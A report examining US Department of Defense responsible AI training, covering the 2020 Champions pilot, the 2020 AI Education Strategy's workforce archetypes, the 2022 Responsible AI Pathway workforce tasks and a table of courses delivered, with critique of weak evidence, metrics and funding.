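# Responsible AI training at the US Department of Defense: the Champions pilot, the 2020 AI Education Strategy and the 2022 workforce plan

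## The Pentagon's AI ethics principles and the Responsible AI Champions pilot

The US Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020, and by April it had announced a first course to teach them. It gave the job to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which it had set up in June 2018 to coordinate AI work across the military services and the rest of the department. However, the JAIC could not direct other parts of DoD or control their budgets, as Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in RSIS's *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), citing the research organisation RAND.

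The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) replaced the JAIC in 2022 and took over responsibility for the ethical principles. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, named it the successor in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), and set a deadline of June 1, 2022, for full operation. Under its charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the CDAO leads the application of the principles and coordinates the development of DoD's AI workforce.

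The principles themselves came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology experts and business leaders that advises the secretary of defense. They cover combat and non-combat uses alike. The official wording is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*; put plainly, the five are:

- **Responsible:** staff use judgment and care with AI, and remain answerable for what they build, field and use.
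- **Equitable:** DoD takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias in its systems.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its makers built it, and its data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use for as long as the system lasts.
- **Governable:** engineers build in ways to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to shut off a deployed system that misbehaves.

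Much of this depends on what people know. A system is traceable only if the relevant staff understand it, so documentation alone is not enough. Lamberth explained that DoD deliberately kept the wording broad because the same five principles had to fit logistics and maintenance as well as warfighting. Contracting officers and test engineers therefore have to work out what "appropriate levels of judgment" means for a particular contract or test plan. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, called writing the principles "the easy part", according to MeriTalk's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Train AI Champions*. DoD calls the practices that put the principles into effect Responsible AI, and the Champions pilot was an early attempt to teach them.

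### How the course ran

Alka Patel, the JAIC's head of AI ethics policy, led the pilot. It ran for nine weeks, from late April to early July 2020, while the JAIC was teleworking because of the pandemic. In an update that May, the JAIC (2020) set out four goals for participants: to learn why AI differs from other technologies and why ethics matters to it; to gain a baseline knowledge of the new principles; to learn from one another and teach the material to their own teams; and to form a lasting community of "Responsible AI Ambassadors". Good teaching can meet the first two goals during the course, but the last two depend on what participants do afterwards, which matters when judging whether the pilot worked.

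The course opened with an initial training, followed by weekly sessions. The JAIC (2020) reported in July that experts from several disciplines taught these sessions through presentations, small-group discussions and case studies. Patel told MeriTalk that the aim was experiential learning "rather than a lecture series", with participants thinking about the principles through their own jobs. A lecture defining "reliable" would be of limited use to a tester, who must judge whether a system performs within its stated use, or to someone in acquisition, who must decide what to require from a vendor before any system exists. The JAIC's announcements do not identify the case studies, so it is hard to tell how close the sessions came to real decisions of this kind.

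The fifteen participants came from functions that included human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and Missions, one of the JAIC's areas of work. Patel included people other than engineers because ethics is "everybody's job", as she put it in the JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. Two of the participants are identifiable. One was Jane Pinelis, who ran the JAIC's testing and evaluation, according to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*. The other was the director of cybersecurity at the Hypatia Project, an outside organisation, who represented the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for AI development. This director also developed training materials for the pilot, according to the Hypatia Project's *Setting the Standard for AI Ethics at the JAIC*.

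All 15 participants in the pilot came from within the JAIC. The JAIC said they were drawn from across its own organisation in May 2020, while the course was running, and repeated this in July 2020 and January 2021. Press reports of the pilot's announcement disagreed on this point. Federal News Network wrote that the JAIC would train "its personnel", while FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* described a group drawn from across the department. A later FedScoop article placed all 15 inside the JAIC. The earlier article may have confused the group with a new Responsible AI Subcommittee, which was covered in the same announcement and did have members from all over DoD.

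The difference matters because people who work in DoD's central AI office have chosen, or at least accepted, a job focused on AI, and their director had publicly backed the principles. A course that goes well with them might go quite differently with a supply officer on a naval base who has to buy an AI tool but has no particular interest in AI.

### What a champion was supposed to do

The JAIC wanted its graduates to return to their own work areas and teach colleagues informally, by advising on the principles as questions came up. It also wanted them to look for new places to apply the principles and to raise concerns as the organisation's "eyes and ears on the ground". Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director by the time the course ended, also expected them to inform policy decisions.

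Champions could teach colleagues with little more than knowledge and some goodwill, but to raise a concern they needed somewhere to take it. The JAIC's public descriptions do not identify an office that would receive such concerns or describe what it would have to do about them. In January 2021, six months after the pilot, Patel still listed "governance structures for escalation and decisioning" among the things the JAIC had to look at. A champion who spotted a problem in the summer of 2020 could certainly have told Patel's team, but it is less clear that anyone would have been required to act.

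The written guidance was also missing. In the FedScoop interview, six months after DoD adopted the principles, JAIC officials said they expected to give employees a detailed guide within another six months, so the course began before there was a guide to teach from. Patel argued that people across DoD had to understand the principles before any policy on them could mean much. The JAIC also hoped that the cohort would help define the principles in practice, which made the participants closer to a working group than a class. Both reasons are sound, but the first champions still left with five broad principles and whatever interpretation they had worked out together.

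### The Microsoft comparison

FedScoop likened the pilot to Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs program, and nearly everything about the Microsoft role could also describe a JAIC champion. Leaders nominate Champs from engineering and sales teams, and the Champs do the work on top of their full-time jobs. They raise awareness, help their teams apply the company's practices and escalate difficult cases. Microsoft describes them as advisers who inform decision-makers "instead of policing".

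Microsoft (2021) described a "hub-and-spoke" system in which the Champs were among the spokes. The hub included an Office of Responsible AI that set policy, a committee of scientific and engineering experts, and a group that built tools for engineers. The company had had an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, since autumn 2019. It had also reviewed more than 200 sensitive uses since July 2019 and turned down some business as a result, including a California police department's plan to run real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a mandatory introductory course, so the Champs' colleagues had at least been introduced to the basic ideas.

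The JAIC had started on some of this. Its subcommittee of about 50 people met monthly on policy. It had put the principles into the statement of work for at least one request for proposals, and it had tried out a "model card", a standard record of how a model was trained, on Project Salus, a pandemic logistics tool. But when it more or less copied the champions role, it had no finished rulebook, and its accounts of the pilot described no review office with the power to stop a project.

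The JAIC's champions had only the principles to work from, and Microsoft's experience suggests why that could be a problem. When the company tried the first version of its Standard with 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams, the teams liked the examples of how concerns can arise but struggled with open-ended considerations. Even with a rulebook, they asked for more concrete requirements. This is Microsoft's account of itself, and the company gave no figures on whether its Champs changed any product. The comparison therefore shows what else a network of champions may need, but not that such a network works.

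### How much "proven initial success" proved

The JAIC announced the end of the pilot on July 8, 2020. Mulchandani called it "an inflection point for the JAIC and DoD AI adoption", and the JAIC justified its plan to expand the course by citing the course's "proven initial success" and very positive feedback from the cohort.

The timing alone makes "proven" hard to accept, because the cohort had finished within the previous week. Participants could have passed things on to colleagues during the course, but since graduating they had had days at most to teach anyone or flag a concern. The third and fourth goals, peer teaching and a working community of ambassadors, could barely be tested yet.

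The first two goals could have been tested easily. A short quiz before the first session and after the last would have given some idea of what participants learned. A better quiz would have described an unfamiliar project and asked which principles it put at risk. The JAIC reported no such test. It also did not report survey scores to support the positive feedback, the number of colleagues taught or concerns raised, or any project that changed course because of something a champion noticed. The 15 participants had just spent nine weeks with a course leader from their own organisation, so they were likely to be kind about the course. Their approval is useful, since a course that bored or annoyed them would be a poor candidate for expansion, but it is only evidence that they liked the course.

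Later accounts did not fill the gap. In January 2021 the JAIC listed the pilot among its successes of the previous year and described its aims, which were to convene 15 people, teach them the principles and "seed a network". The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a CDAO fact sheet published that September, has a section on training highlights that does not mention the Champions. The closest thing to a participant's view comes from Pinelis, who told FedScoop that her team had tried to build ethics into every part of testing and evaluation. This is what one would want from a champion in her position, but it was already her job before the course, and she did not credit the course with it.

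Good evidence shows that the course ran for its full nine weeks and that 15 people completed it. The JAIC's public accounts do not show whether participants learned much or whether the pilot changed the JAIC's work. That is forgivable in a first pilot. Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesman, said at the launch that the goal was to learn from it to build something more robust, and Patel later acknowledged that her team would "most likely make mistakes". But these accounts do not justify calling the pilot "proven" or expanding it on that basis.

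### The plan for a second pilot

From the start, the plan was to expand the program. By late summer 2020, Patel was talking with the military services and other Components (DoD's term for its major parts, such as a military department or a combatant command) about bringing the program to them. In January 2021, the JAIC announced that she would launch a second Champions pilot that spring, this time in the wider DoD.

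In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy' in 2021* (2021), Patel said the goals would stay much the same while the format and structure changed. She wanted a network of champions across the Components who could help people in their own areas, consult each other, and report what was and wasn't working so that the JAIC could adjust its policies and guidance. The reporting was a real addition because the first cohort sat close to the people writing the guidance, while champions in the services could tell the JAIC things it couldn't easily learn otherwise.

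Champions in the Components would also face more difficulty. Patel expected Components to need autonomy to carry out Responsible AI with their own resources and workflows, so a champion in an Army contracting office, for example, would depend on local managers for time and support. In the same Nextgov article, Lamberth predicted institutional resistance, partly because of the institution's size and partly because of unfamiliarity with AI. The annual defense law that Congress had just passed did strengthen the JAIC's position by moving it directly under the deputy secretary of defense and giving it authority to buy its own technology. The January announcements did not include the number of places in the pilot, a list of participating Components or a measure for judging the result.

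## The 2020 AI Education Strategy and its responsible AI content

While the JAIC was teaching its 15 champions, it was also working on an AI education plan for everyone employed by DoD. Congress had only asked for a strategy for teaching AI to "service members in relevant occupational fields". Section 256 of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets defense policy, gave the secretary of defense 270 days to deliver that strategy and an implementation plan. Shanahan, who was about to retire as the JAIC's director, called the response one of the center's "cornerstone projects" for the next year, according to MeriTalk's *AI Training Priority for Departing JAIC Director*.

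Congress listed nine subjects for the curriculum and let the secretary add others. Several were technical, such as AI design, software coding, and how neural networks reach decisions. Two were military: possible applications, and the effect of AI on strategy and doctrine. The rest were ethical issues, potential biases, weaknesses in the technology, and opportunities and risks. DoD was therefore legally required to teach about the ethics and failings of AI.

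The Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy*, dated September 2020, goes well beyond "relevant occupational fields" to cover active-duty troops, reservists and civilian employees in every career field. DoD's reason was that technical and non-technical staff have to work together to deliver and use AI. That seems right, since the people who write contracts and approve budgets can shape an AI system as much as the people who code it. However, the strategy did not promise to train everyone soon, and most of the workforce was far back in the queue for training.

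### Delivery first

The Education Strategy's one priority objective was "to accelerate the delivery of AI capabilities at scale", so DoD prioritized training for the people who could speed up delivery. These were senior leaders, who could change policy and create demand for AI, and integrated product teams, the groups of product managers and AI developers who build and deliver the tools. DoD also planned to work out how AI jobs relate to jobs in software, cyber and IT, and to certify and track staff with AI skills.

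Although AI and data technicians belong to the product teams, DoD delayed their training until it had the shared computing platforms they would work on. End users would also wait for training until their tools arrived.

To plan all this, DoD sorted its workforce into six archetypes, groups of people who need to know similar things about AI.

| Archetype | Who belongs to it | When DoD planned to train them |
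|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Senior leaders, who change culture and policy so that DoD can adopt AI responsibly | First |
| Drive AI | Staff such as contracting officers, who help get AI tools bought and delivered | Early, starting with a pilot in October 2020 |
| Create AI | Developers, who build the tools | Early, as part of the product teams |
| Embed AI | Technicians, who run AI systems in support of end users | Once the shared platforms are available |
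| Facilitate AI | Product managers and others who connect the builders with the users | Early, as part of the product teams |
| Employ AI | End users, who make up the majority of the workforce | When their tools arrive |

The archetypes group people by what they do with AI, not by rank or branch of service. A general and a senior civilian can both be in Lead AI. Two sergeants in the same battalion can belong to different archetypes if one maintains an AI system and the other only uses it.

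### From archetype to course

What somebody should study depends first on their archetype. Each archetype has learning outcomes, which describe what its members should know or be able to do after training. DoD then set out what they need to learn in eight competency areas: foundational concepts, AI applications, AI delivery, AI enablement, responsible AI, data management and visualization, software development and coding, and mathematics and statistics. The level varies by archetype, so a developer needs far more coding than a general does. Those levels determine the curriculum, which DoD assembled from building blocks that several archetypes could share. A "learning journey" then puts the blocks in order.

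A contracting officer falls under Drive AI, while an infantry soldier falls under Employ AI. The contracting officer makes important choices before a tool exists. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to document its training data, DoD may struggle to get that documentation later, and without it, meeting the "traceable" principle will be difficult. The officer therefore needs to know a fair amount about AI delivery and responsible AI, but little or no coding. Training also has to come early, and the strategy's first pilot was for 84 acquisition and requirements staff.

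The soldier's training would start much later than the contracting officer's. If the soldier's unit received a camera system that labels vehicles, training under the strategy would come with the camera and cover what the system does well, where it goes wrong, and the AI concepts needed to understand why. A soldier whose unit never receives an AI tool might get no AI training. This is reasonable because a soldier can't misuse a system the unit doesn't have, while a contracting officer can do damage years before anyone switches the system on.

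The scheme depends on knowing who belongs where, which is hard to tell from job titles alone because they don't identify people such as an intelligence analyst who builds models on the side. This was a weak point for DoD, which acknowledged in the strategy that it had no consistent way to coordinate, assess or track AI skills. A year later, the JAIC interviewed people from 16 DoD organizations, and 11 of the organizations said they hadn't started their own AI workforce strategies partly because the AI workforce hadn't been defined. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported these figures in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GAO found that DoD had still not fully defined or identified its AI workforce by December 2023.

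Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, suggested recording each position's archetype in the two-digit function code that every DoD position already carried, since the existing codes were outdated and little used. This would at least have let a training office list everyone in the Drive AI archetype.

The boundaries between archetypes were also open to revision. When MIT researchers designed AI training for the Air Force, they combined six categories of personnel into three, according to MIT News: Lead-Drive for people making strategic decisions, Create-Embed for technical workers, and Facilitate-Employ for end users. Merging Facilitate with Employ grouped product managers with end users, whereas the DoD scheme had placed product managers near the top of its priority order and end users last. DoD ordered a review of the archetypes in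 2022.

### Where responsible AI fits

Responsible AI is one of the eight competency areas, but it doesn't cover everything Congress asked for on the subject. A table in the Education Strategy matches each item in Section 256 to a competency. It puts ethical issues under responsible AI, but bias and the technology's weaknesses under AI applications. Opportunities, risks and how machine learning systems make decisions come under foundational concepts.

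Splitting the material up like this makes bias easier to understand, because students learn about it in a lesson on a particular kind of system, and they may take it more seriously there than in a separate ethics class. But two of the five AI Ethical Principles, "equitable" and "reliable", are largely about bias and system failure. If a different instructor teaches those topics in a different course, students may never connect them to the principles. Anyone checking whether DoD taught responsible AI would also have to look at three competencies instead of one.

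DoD planned a common course called "Responsible AI for DoD", which would have given people in different jobs the same starting point. The Champions pilot had offered something similar to a small group. A common course could reach many more people, though probably with less of the discussion that Patel thought was important.

The department's general rule was to use industry course material wherever it could and develop its own only for needs unique to DoD. Responsible use was one of those needs, which makes sense because a commercial course on AI ethics is unlikely to cover the law of armed conflict or explain what a commander remains answerable for. This made responsible AI harder to deliver than most of the curriculum. DoD could buy a decent course on coding or statistics straight away, but it had to develop its own responsible AI material, and in September 2020 the JAIC was still working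 on the detailed guide to the principles that such a course would need.

More seriously, the learning outcomes for five of the archetypes mention ethics, but those for Employ AI do not. Employ AI covers most of the workforce, including the people who will act on an AI system's output.

DoD may still have intended to teach end users some ethics. The outcomes are summaries, and DoD set the level of each competency separately, so the curriculum can include a subject that the outcomes don't mention. DoD also wanted end users to understand the strengths and limitations of their tools, which covers a good part of what "reliable" means in practice.

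Teaching the limitations of AI is different from teaching its ethics. A soldier using a camera that labels vehicles should know that it makes more mistakes in fog. The soldier should also know that the camera's label does not excuse firing on a civilian truck, and that there is someone to tell if the camera keeps mistaking buses for troop carriers. A lesson on limitations covers the fog but could easily leave out the rest. The "responsible" principle applies to people who use AI as well as to those who build it, so it is strange that the strategy's outcomes for users omit it.

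### Who would do the work, and how DoD would measure it

The Components would continue developing AI courses for their own needs, while the JAIC would handle the needs they shared. It would measure progress across DoD, provide computing platforms on which students at the service academies and DoD universities could practice, and help the Components combine overlapping courses. DoD worded this last task cautiously. The JAIC would "seek to assist" the Components in consolidating their courses, and it could offer little more because it had no power to direct them.

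This arrangement suited developer training better than responsible AI. The Air Force had its own reasons to train developers and would probably have done so even without the JAIC. Responsible AI was a shared need that industry couldn't meet, so it depended more on the JAIC, and then on each Component finding time for material it had not asked for.

Performance indicators could have encouraged the Components to make that time. DoD set 12 for the strategy, but none is specific to responsible AI. General indicators, such as the number of people who complete a course, might still capture some ethics training if the course includes it. But a Component could do well on all 12 while cutting its ethics teaching to a few slides, and the JAIC could not tell from the indicators. This was a missed opportunity, because the law Congress passed had named ethics, bias and AI's weaknesses, and DoD had to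 track its progress anyway. DoD could easily have added an indicator for the share of each archetype that had completed "Responsible AI for DoD". A test of what people had learned would have been better, though it would have cost more.

The CDAO now suggests that organizations ask themselves how they "assess and measure the effectiveness" of their AI training. The 2020 indicators did not provide a way to do this for responsible AI.

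### Should end users have had to wait?

DoD's first reason for training people in this order is the working time that training takes. A large retraining program in industry might cover 100,000 employees, and DoD has far more people than that. If a million people attend a one-hour course, it takes a million working hours. DoD therefore wanted to put off training for some groups "until absolutely necessary".

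The other part of the case is about skills people can't yet use. DoD described training technicians before they had platforms to work on as "early-to-need". People forget what they don't practice, and a technician who has learned to maintain AI systems but has none to maintain may well look for another job. The Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* gives this some support. The board, which had also proposed the ethical principles, wanted DoD to pay more attention to the data and computing resources its workforce would need, along with training. Its advice doesn't make early training for technicians any more useful, though it could also be a reason to build the platforms faster.

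Some evidence also supports starting with leaders. Andrés Felipe Salazar-Gomez, a research scientist who worked on the MIT program for the Air Force, told MIT News that leaders inside DoD "were questioning if training in AI is worth it or not", and that convincing them was a priority. Senior officers who doubt the value of a course are unlikely to release their staff to take it.

The order of training is harder to defend for end users. Gehlhaus and colleagues, who interviewed 31 experts from the services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, argued that AI succeeds only with a whole team, "from the coders to the end users". They recommended targeted training for operators, acquisition staff and senior leaders. This suggests that operators belong among the early groups, where they could tell developers what would go wrong in the field before the design is final. However, Gehlhaus and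 colleagues did not call for training everybody at once, and their definition of the AI workforce leaves out people who only use the tools.

The line between using a system and maintaining it may also be less clear than the archetypes imply. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), which describes an experimental curriculum combining robotics with training for AI users, reports that the CDAO has identified possible AI tasks for enlisted personnel, including collecting data and evaluating models. The paper gives the example of a visual recognition system that fails because its surroundings don't match its training data. Trainees who understood the problem could collect better data and send it in for retraining. The example illustrates what training could do and is not a measured result. Training that arrives with the tool could cover this, but DoD would have to deliver it on time and teach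 more than how to operate the tool. When training is tied to deployment, a program that is late or over budget can cut the lessons to save money, leaving soldiers who took no earlier course without that knowledge.

The 2020 strategy assumed that DoD would decide when soldiers received an AI tool and could schedule training to match. Commercial chatbots created a problem that DoD had not planned for, because anyone with a phone can use one before the department issues anything. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single use to build a lesson around.

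Congress has since pushed for wider access through Section 222 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The section modified the education strategy and required DoD to make AI courses available to members of the armed forces within 180 days, according to *Modification to artificial intelligence education strategy*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This did not overturn DoD's argument about cost, because making a course available costs much less than making people take it.

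In May 2026, DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates basic AI training course for all troops* (2026) reported that the Marine Corps had made a basic AI course compulsory for every Marine. Marines take it once, and new recruits have 12 months to finish it. The material links to GenAI.mil, the generative AI platform that the military services have adopted, and covers the use of commercial language models. The Marines followed the 2020 plan in training end users once they had a tool. But the course "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise" and goes to all Marines whatever their job, whereas DoD had wanted end users to be trained for each specific application and had argued against training the entire workforce in the near term.

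The case for delay is therefore strong for technicians and for lessons about a particular tool, but much weaker for the basics of responsible use. The basics don't depend on a computing platform and change little from one tool to the next, and people need them before they first rely on an AI system's answer.

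## The workforce tasks in the 2022 Responsible AI Pathway

Under the Education Strategy, the JAIC could only hope that the Components would find time to teach responsible AI. Hicks had the authority to tell them to. On May 26, 2021, she signed a memorandum, which the Department of Defense (2021) addressed to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defense agencies. In it she reaffirmed the AI Ethical Principles and named six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice:

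1. RAI Governance: oversight and clear policies, for DoD as a whole and inside each Component.
2. Warfighter Trust: training for the people who operate AI systems, plus testing and monitoring that give them good reason to rely on those systems.
3. AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk while DoD develops or buys AI.
4. Requirements Validation: responsible AI in the formal requirements that a new system has to meet.
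5. Responsible AI Ecosystem: work with allies, companies, universities and other parts of government.
6. AI Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping staff who can apply responsible AI.

Hicks assigned a Responsible AI Working Council to turn these into a plan. Its members were colonels, Navy captains and civilians of similar rank from the military departments, the Joint Staff, US Special Operations Command and more than a dozen other offices. The JAIC had to train them within 30 days of their appointment, using a course based on the Champions pilot. The format was promising, but nobody had published evidence that the pilot taught people much. The council members were still a good choice of students because they came from offices that controlled budgets, personnel rules and purchasing, whereas the first champions all worked for the JAIC.

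The council's plan was to include timelines and, where applicable, metrics. Hicks wanted the final version within 150 days, which meant late October 2021. The CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), which announced that she had signed it, is dated June 22, 2022, about eight months after that deadline.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway has 64 lines of effort, or numbered tasks, each with one or more responsible offices. Thirteen of them come under AI Workforce. Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which was supporting the CDAO, described their shared goal in her slides *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022). Every member of the "AI workforce" should understand the technology and how to apply responsible AI, to the level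 that the duties of their archetype require. The Education Strategy's archetypes include end users, so the goal ought to cover them too. But an office could also read "AI workforce" as only the specialists, which could leave out most of DoD.

### Group 6.1: finding and keeping skilled people

Task 6.1.1 is to build a way to identify and track AI expertise across DoD. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s long-awaited ‘Responsible AI’ pathway highlights flexibility, ‘trust’*, this meant building on existing personnel-coding efforts and developing standard codes. DoD would first define a work role, such as testing AI models, by its tasks and required skills. It would then attach a code for that role to records in its personnel systems. A training office could search for the code to find who does the work, then compare that list with its course records.

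Defined work roles are of little use to a training office until their codes are attached to people's records. GAO later found that DoD had defined AI work roles but had not made any organization responsible for the remaining steps, such as entering the codes in its various data systems, DefenseScoop reported.

The next task is a gap analysis of the six archetypes, to find out whether their members need more skills to carry out responsible AI. The analysis gave DoD a chance to notice that the learning outcomes for end users left out ethics. It would be most useful before anyone revised the curriculum, because course writers need to know what is missing.

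The rest of the group deals with career fields and recruitment. A career field is an official occupation with its own path to promotion. Without one, an officer who becomes good at testing AI may have to leave that work to advance, and DoD then has to train a replacement. Recruitment can bring in skills that take years to teach, but someone hired from a software company will still need to learn how the AI Ethical Principles apply to military work. DoD acknowledged in the Pathway that it had to pair training with recruitment and retention. The CDAO and DoD's chief information officer were drafting a separate digital workforce strategy at the time, so there was some risk of two sets of plans for the same staff.

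### Group 6.2: one curriculum for many schools

The second group starts with a standard curriculum for the whole of DoD, which the Components would use in their own training. A shared curriculum helps when services work together. For example, Army and Navy testers assessing the same system should agree on what evidence they need to call it "reliable".

The same group of tasks includes training standards, which matter because "using the curriculum" could mean anything from a nine-week course to ten slides. A good standard would describe what people must be able to do after the training. For example, a contracting officer might have to notice that a draft contract gives DoD no right to see the vendor's test results. The group also includes a separate task for acquisition staff, which fits the early place the Education Strategy gave them.

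The last part of the group is a study of whether DoD needs an annual AI ethics course. Smith compared the idea to Cyber Awareness, the online cybersecurity training that DoD staff take every year. Such a course could reach end users in every Component before anyone classified them by archetype or issued them a tool. But it would take up many working hours, and many people click through annual online training without learning much. DoD had good reason to study the idea before requiring the course for everyone, but it could have run a trial in a few units during the study.

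### Group 6.3: champions who train other champions

In the third group, DoD took the Champions program out of the JAIC. The program would run every year across the department and grow by training trainers. The group also covers communities of practice, in which people doing similar work share problems and solutions, and the use of outside courses.

Training trainers is the part that could change how many people are taught. A central team that teaches 15 people a year reaches 75 in five years. If the graduates also teach, the same team can reach many more. In the invented example below, each class has 15 students, and each graduate who becomes a trainer teaches one class.

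| Round | If every graduate teaches | If one graduate in three teaches |
|---|---|---|
| First class, taught by the central team | 15 | 15 |
| Classes taught by the first graduates | 225 | 75 |
| Classes taught by the second round of graduates | 3,375 | 375 |
| Total trained | 3,615 | 465 |

The central team teaches one class in both cases. The total falls by almost seven-eighths because fewer graduates go on to teach, and the loss compounds with each round. The participation rate would depend heavily on managers. To reach the higher total, graduates would have to teach 240 classes on top of their normal jobs, and if each class lasted nine weeks like the original pilot, many managers would object.

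Quality could also fall from one round to the next. Experts in several disciplines taught the pilot's students, but a student in the third round would learn from a trainer who had taken the course once, taught by another trainer who had also taken it once. Someone who knows a subject may not be able to lead a good discussion about it, so trainers need practice in teaching as well as a set of slides. They also need somewhere to send questions they can't answer.

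Even a good trainer's knowledge can go out of date when policy changes. In January 2026, DoD issued a new AI strategy under which Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, as GAO reported that October. Someone who trained in 2023 would not have learned that condition. Unless the CDAO kept a list of trainers and sent them new material, they could teach different policies under the same name. A community of practice would help by letting trainers compare what they were teaching.

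### Firm promises and loose ones

The wording of the 13 tasks ranges from firm to very loose. A task to "deliver annually" is firm, because an outsider can check whether the Champions program ran in a given year. A task to "explore the need" for an ethics course commits DoD only to considering one, so an office could complete it by deciding against the course, without training anyone. The gap analysis falls in between, since it requires a definite product but doesn't oblige anyone to fill the gaps. The number of completed tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much training took place.

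The tasks also depend on different offices. The CDAO could do much of the work itself on the gap analysis, the standard curriculum and the Champions program. The Components are responsible for getting the curriculum into local courses, through their RAI leads, the people each Component names to carry out its part of the Pathway. The CDAO told GAO that naming these leads was one of the first lines of effort to be finished. Personnel offices have to act on codes and career fields, and acquisition offices on the training of their own staff. The tracking task was especially vulnerable to delay because the CDAO might have to wait for another office to change its database.

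None of the 13 tasks has a deadline in the Pathway. Breaking Defense reported that the lines of effort came with estimated timeframes, but under the text, the responsible offices set the dates for these tasks. Even "deliver annually" has no first year, so an office could put off the program without missing a date. Letting offices propose dates was sensible because they usually know better than a central drafting team how long their work will take. However, Hicks had asked for timelines, and DoD could have given each office 60 days to publish one. The offices would have kept their flexibility, and Congress or GAO could have seen which tasks were late.

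### Training from vendors and measures of adoption

Some of the most practical training is outside the workforce section. Task 2.2.1, under the Warfighter Trust tenet, requires vendors to provide training before DoD fields their system. The tenet aims for "justified confidence," meaning that operators should know enough about a system to rely on it when it works well and doubt it when it doesn't. The task keeps the Education Strategy's idea that end users learn when their tool arrives, and adds a useful condition, since late training should now delay fielding.

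The vendor knows the system best but has a reason to play down its weaknesses. For example, a company selling software that identifies vehicles from the air may teach soldiers how to operate it but spend less time on how often it confuses a farm truck with a military one. DoD should therefore have its own testers check the vendor's lesson or teach the part about failures.

DoD also can't bind a company with an internal strategy, so the duty has to go into the contract. Under a separate Pathway task, the CDAO was to develop a toolkit for acquisition staff with standard contract clauses, including ones for independent government testing and for "requesting training and documentation from vendors". A request is weaker than a requirement, but a contracting officer who understands the difference could insist on the training and on seeing the test results behind it, which is another reason to train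 acquisition staff early.

Task 1.1.3, under RAI Governance, deals with metrics for the adoption of responsible AI. This improved on the Education Strategy, which had no indicator for responsible AI. The number of Components that use the standard curriculum would show how widely it had spread. To find out whether the curriculum worked, the CDAO would need to measure how well people did their jobs, for example by giving trained and untrained testers the same flawed system and comparing how many faults each group found.

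Under the same tenet, DoD set a goal of giving users and developers "clear mechanisms" to report potential concerns, which the first champions had lacked.

### Central guidance, local budgets

DoD rejected "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements" in the Pathway. The CDAO would write guidance and policy and the Components would carry them out, an approach CDAO officials described to GAO as "federated". There is a strong argument for handling training this way. An intelligence agency that uses AI to search satellite images has different risks from an office that uses it to predict when trucks will need repairs, and each can find better examples for its own staff than a central team could. The Components also run their own schools and control their people's time.

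The arrangement depends on Components using the Working Council to share what they learn. The Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the GAO findings in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four Components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other Components' practices while it was building its own governance structure.

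The other weakness is funding, because the Pathway leaves the Components to find the staff and resources for their own tasks. A large service with an established AI school might add a responsible AI module at little extra cost, while a small defense agency might have to choose between sending its only data scientist on a nine-week course and keeping a project running. Even with a shared curriculum, the training a Component's staff receive could depend more on its budget than on the risks of its AI systems.

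This was a realistic worry, because even the centrally led work ran short of resources. According to GAO, DoD's August 2024 plan aimed to code its AI work roles by September 2026, but DoD said it needed more funding to finish. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. DoD could have reduced the unevenness by paying centrally for a basic course and the trainers' time, and leaving the Components to fund only the lessons specific to their work.

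## What training was delivered and how many people it reached

DoD planned or ran at least ten AI courses and training programs after the first Champions pilot. Most covered AI in general, and some included responsible AI as one of several topics. The only ones entirely about responsible AI were two online courses that the CDAO ordered in 2023. The table includes two kinds of numbers because some offices announced the number of places and others counted participants.

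| When | Course | People | Responsible AI content | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 (planned) | Six-week acquisition pilot | 84 places | AI ethics, one of several topics | None found |
| February 2022 | JAIC pilots for the archetypes | "Thousands" | A component for each archetype | None found |
| June 2022 | First executive course | About 24 | Ethics, one of several topics | Positive feedback |
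| August 2022 | Introductory AI pilot | About 1,200 | None found | Survey of participants |
| October 2022 | Air Force and MIT "Lead AI" pilot | 200 | None found | None found |
| January to September 2023 | Courses for senior leaders | 11 sessions, no attendance found | One of six learning objectives | None found |
| From October 2023 | Two online responsible AI courses | No figure found | All of it | Tests planned, no results found |
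| November 2023 | Digital On-Demand library | Open to all staff, no figure for learners | None found | Survey from the August 2022 pilot |
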